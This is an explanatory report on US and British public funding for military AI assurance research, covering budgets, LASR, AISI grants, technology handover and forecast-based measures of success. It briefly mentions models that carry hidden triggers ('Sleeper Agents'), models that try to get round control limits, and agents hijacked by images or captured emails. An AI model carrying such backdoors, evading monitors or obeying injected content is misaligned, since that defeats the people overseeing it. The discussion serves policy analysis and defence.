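The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first with a separate line for autonomy and AI. MeriTalk reports that this line totaled $13.4 billion and covered drones, driverless ground vehicles, boats, underwater systems and software. Of this, $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. Congress had not settled a figure for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026.

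In July 2025, the CDAO signed separate contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The ceilings add up to $800 million, but the department could pay much less, and it has since broken with Anthropic.

Adding such figures together would be a mistake, because they measure different things.

| Money | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US autonomy and AI, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | A request for one year |
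| AI and automation, within that total | $200 million | A request for one year |
| Contracts with four AI companies, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Ceilings |
| Kitware's testing work for AIQ | $3.7 million | One contract |
| British cross-government security fund, cyber and technology, 2024–25 | £124.6 million | Money spent in one year |
| The same, 2026–27 | £118.5 million | A plan for one year |
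| Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, November 2024 | £8.22 million | Initial funding |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million | An announced increase |

The share of AI spending that goes to assurance cannot be calculated, because none of these figures lists assurance separately. An army may pay for testing through a drone's development contract, a software licence or the running costs of a test range. The $200 million for AI and automation is neither a minimum nor a maximum for assurance spending, since some of it will pay for other things and some testing money will come from other budget lines.

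*Expert Survey* (2025) divides research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas, grouped in 20 categories. If agencies labelled every grant and contract with one of those categories, anyone could add up the public money spent on each. For mixed contracts, the label would also need to give the percentage spent on that category. Otherwise, a drone maker could count its whole programme as robustness research.

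One published figure points to less money for testing. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year when he halved the Pentagon's operational test office in 2025. Those savings are larger than the whole request for AI and automation, though the office oversees tests of every kind of weapon.

Britain's funding increase for the AI Security Institute is part of a package of about £600 million announced on 24 October 2026. The largest part, £165 million, is for defence against biological threats, and £130 million is for cyber defences. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the institute as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating frontier models.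 Little of the institute's work is specifically military, so only part of the increase pays for the kind of assurance an army needs.

### What did the AI Action Plan propose?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how frontier models work inside, and that this makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, which funds university science. The programme would cover three subjects:

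- interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal activity why it gives a particular answer
- control, which means keeping a model within limits even if it tries to get round them
- robustness against adversarial attacks

The plan also called for hackathons where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, and for the next national research strategy to prioritize these subjects.

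Interpretability would help an army most where test results can mislead, because researchers who can read a model's internal activity might find a hidden trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. If they miss it, control would help because a monitor could still stop the model from acting.

The plan provided no money by itself. It also proposed that the Pentagon adopt AI faster, which can happen whether or not the research does. DARPA has since hired BAE Systems to develop attacks for its red-team programme, SABER, work that fits the plan's proposal on robustness. Another programme, AIQ, had begun before the plan appeared. Neither programme is mainly about interpretability or control. Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered research on reliability but made it depend on money from Congress, so 11 months after the plan, at least some of this research still lacked secure funding.

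Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute would distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI systems act according to people's goals. The money comes from a consortium, so the sum isn't the government's contribution.

### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

Pat McFadden, a senior minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. It is a partnership between several organisations rather than a single building full of scientists. (LASR Labs, a London research group, is a separate body.)

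| Partner | Role |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Ten doctoral students to begin with, across five departments, and studies of AI supply chains |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research for national security, and links with other universities |
| Queen's University Belfast | Development and demonstration of AI-based security technology |
| Plexal, an innovation company | Work with industry, and help in bringing products to market |

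The Foreign Office leads the programme, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre take part. Sims also lists Dstl and the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, as participants. He reports that LASR planned to work with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

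The government intended its initial £8.22 million to attract further funding from industry. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* calls this a "catalytic funding model". LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship* gave interested organisations until 31 March 2025 to get in touch. Plexal announced the network equipment company Cisco as the first technology partner, and Cisco has since sponsored programmes for small firms.

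Knowing how much private money each public pound attracted would help in judging the model. If Cisco had put in £1 million, each public pound would have attracted about 12 pence. There seems to be no published figure for Cisco's contribution, and even a large one might include work that the company would have done anyway.

Later public funding is hard to trace because of where LASR's money first came from. The Integrated Security Fund, which supports security work across departments, paid for LASR "initially", according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Doughty, 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) says the fund favours trials that a department can later take over and expand. LASR's survival may therefore depend on a department choosing to keep paying for it.

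The fund's published tables have no line for LASR, only a total for cyber and technology. Jarvis (2025), the security minister, put that total at £99 million for 2025–26, after spending of £124.6 million the year before. Jarvis (2026) plans £118.5 million for 2026–27, falling to £100.5 million in 2028–29. The government can redirect a fifth of the fund's allocations in 2027–28 and 2028–29. If it cut evenly across the fund, cyber and technology could lose about £42 million over those two years. These totals don't show whether LASR's own budget has grown or shrunk. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund (ISF)* (2026) also says that the fund leaves some sensitive programmes out of its published summaries.

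Results are just as hard to assess. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* names supply chains, AI agents and infrastructure as its subjects, but papers that credit the laboratory are hard to find. Doughty told Parliament that most of LASR's work would be classified, so the shortage of papers is weak evidence that it has achieved little. Still, the shortage means that the public case for LASR rests more on its plans than on its findings.

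One public output is a white paper that Cisco describes as the result of a year's work with LASR. Cisco's announcement ends by inviting readers to contact the company about building controls together. The paper may be useful, but Cisco sells security products, so it has the kind of stake in the paper that public funding was supposed to avoid.

### Open grants and secret centres

The AI Security Institute's grants are easier to assess. The UK government's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects, and the institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports more than a hundred applications in three months. Applications are evidence of demand rather than results, but some of the institute's grants have led to publicly available papers. For example, one contributor to *MIP against Agent* (2025) had one of the institute's fast grants.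 The paper shows how images can hijack AI agents that operate a computer, a danger that GARD, TrojAI and SABER have hardly addressed.

In the United States, the NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from theft and manipulation. The centre has published advice with allied agencies on deploying AI systems securely. Companies and armies can judge that advice, but the NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot compare the centre's cost with LASR's.

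A government needs both open and secret research. Open grants let other researchers repeat an attack and find mistakes in a defence. A secret centre can study a real weapon without telling an enemy how to defeat it. But officials who fund secret work need some other way to find mistakes, such as a second cleared team that repeats a sample of the experiments.

### From research to use

LASR's route to users runs through small companies. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* describes its first programme, in which industry spent six weeks checking whether new security products were useful. LASR ran another on AI agents in 2025. For a later programme on supply chains, Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names three firms:

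- Mind Foundry, an Oxford University spin-out that works on defence, turns sensor data into information for decisions.
- Secure Agentics monitors AI agents and steps in when they misbehave.
- Tikos Technologies examines models' internal activity for weaknesses.

The last two address dangers that matter to an army. A monitor could stop a staff officer's AI agent after a captured email had hijacked it, and a tool that examines a model's internals might find a trojan before the model enters service. But selection for a programme does not show that either product works. Plexal does not report that a ministry has adopted any of them, or how they performed against a red team.

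The firms own these products and will maintain them as long as customers pay. If a firm fails or changes direction, its users could be left with a detector that recognises only old attacks. A government that relies on such a tool could ask the firm to leave a copy of the code with a third party, and keep a few staff who can update it.

DARPA's GARD programme got further, because the CDAO received some of its tools for testing defences. MeriTalk reports that many of the office's leaders and technical staff have left since the start of the second Trump administration, and the Pentagon has moved the office under its head of research and engineering. The tools may still be in use, but relying on one office for a handover is risky, because test software needs new attacks every year and people who understand the old ones.

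Handovers would be easier to judge if each research contract named the office that would receive the result, the person responsible for it and the funding for its first three years. An official could then check a year later whether anyone had used the result. Without such a plan, a programme can meet all its research targets without changing the systems that troops use.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

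Papers, doctoral students and sponsored start-ups are easy to count, but an army could have more of all three and still field bad systems. They are also hard to credit to one funder. *MIP against Agent*, for example, acknowledges British, European and Austrian public funding and thanks about twenty companies and other organisations.

A better measure is how often the research changed a decision. A funder could count the systems that an army repaired, restricted or rejected because of a new test, then use independent trials to check whether the army was right. The funder could also record how long engineers took to repair a weakness in fielded systems after researchers found it.

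To find out whether confidence has become better justified, the funder has to compare what officials expected with what happened. Suppose that officials state how likely each of 40 systems is to pass an independent field trial. They say 90 per cent for every system, and 28 pass. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores zero. These officials score:

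(28 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9²) / 40 = 0.25

Now suppose that they had first used a test from a research programme, and had given 30 systems a 90 per cent chance and the other ten a 10 per cent chance. If 27 of the 30 passed and one of the ten did, the score would be:

(27 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 40 = 0.09

The officials' average confidence would have fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, matching the true pass rate, and they would know which systems to worry about. Some ministers might still take the drop for failure. Lowering every forecast to 70 per cent would have improved the score only to 0.21, so most of the gain comes from telling good systems from bad ones.

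Scores might also improve after the programme because the later systems were easier to judge. To rule this out, the funder could give the new test to a random half of the weapon programmes a year before the rest and compare the two groups' forecasts. The trials would cost money, and 40 systems may be too few to detect a small improvement. But even a laboratory like LASR, whose work is mostly secret, could publish the two scores without revealing any system's weaknesses.
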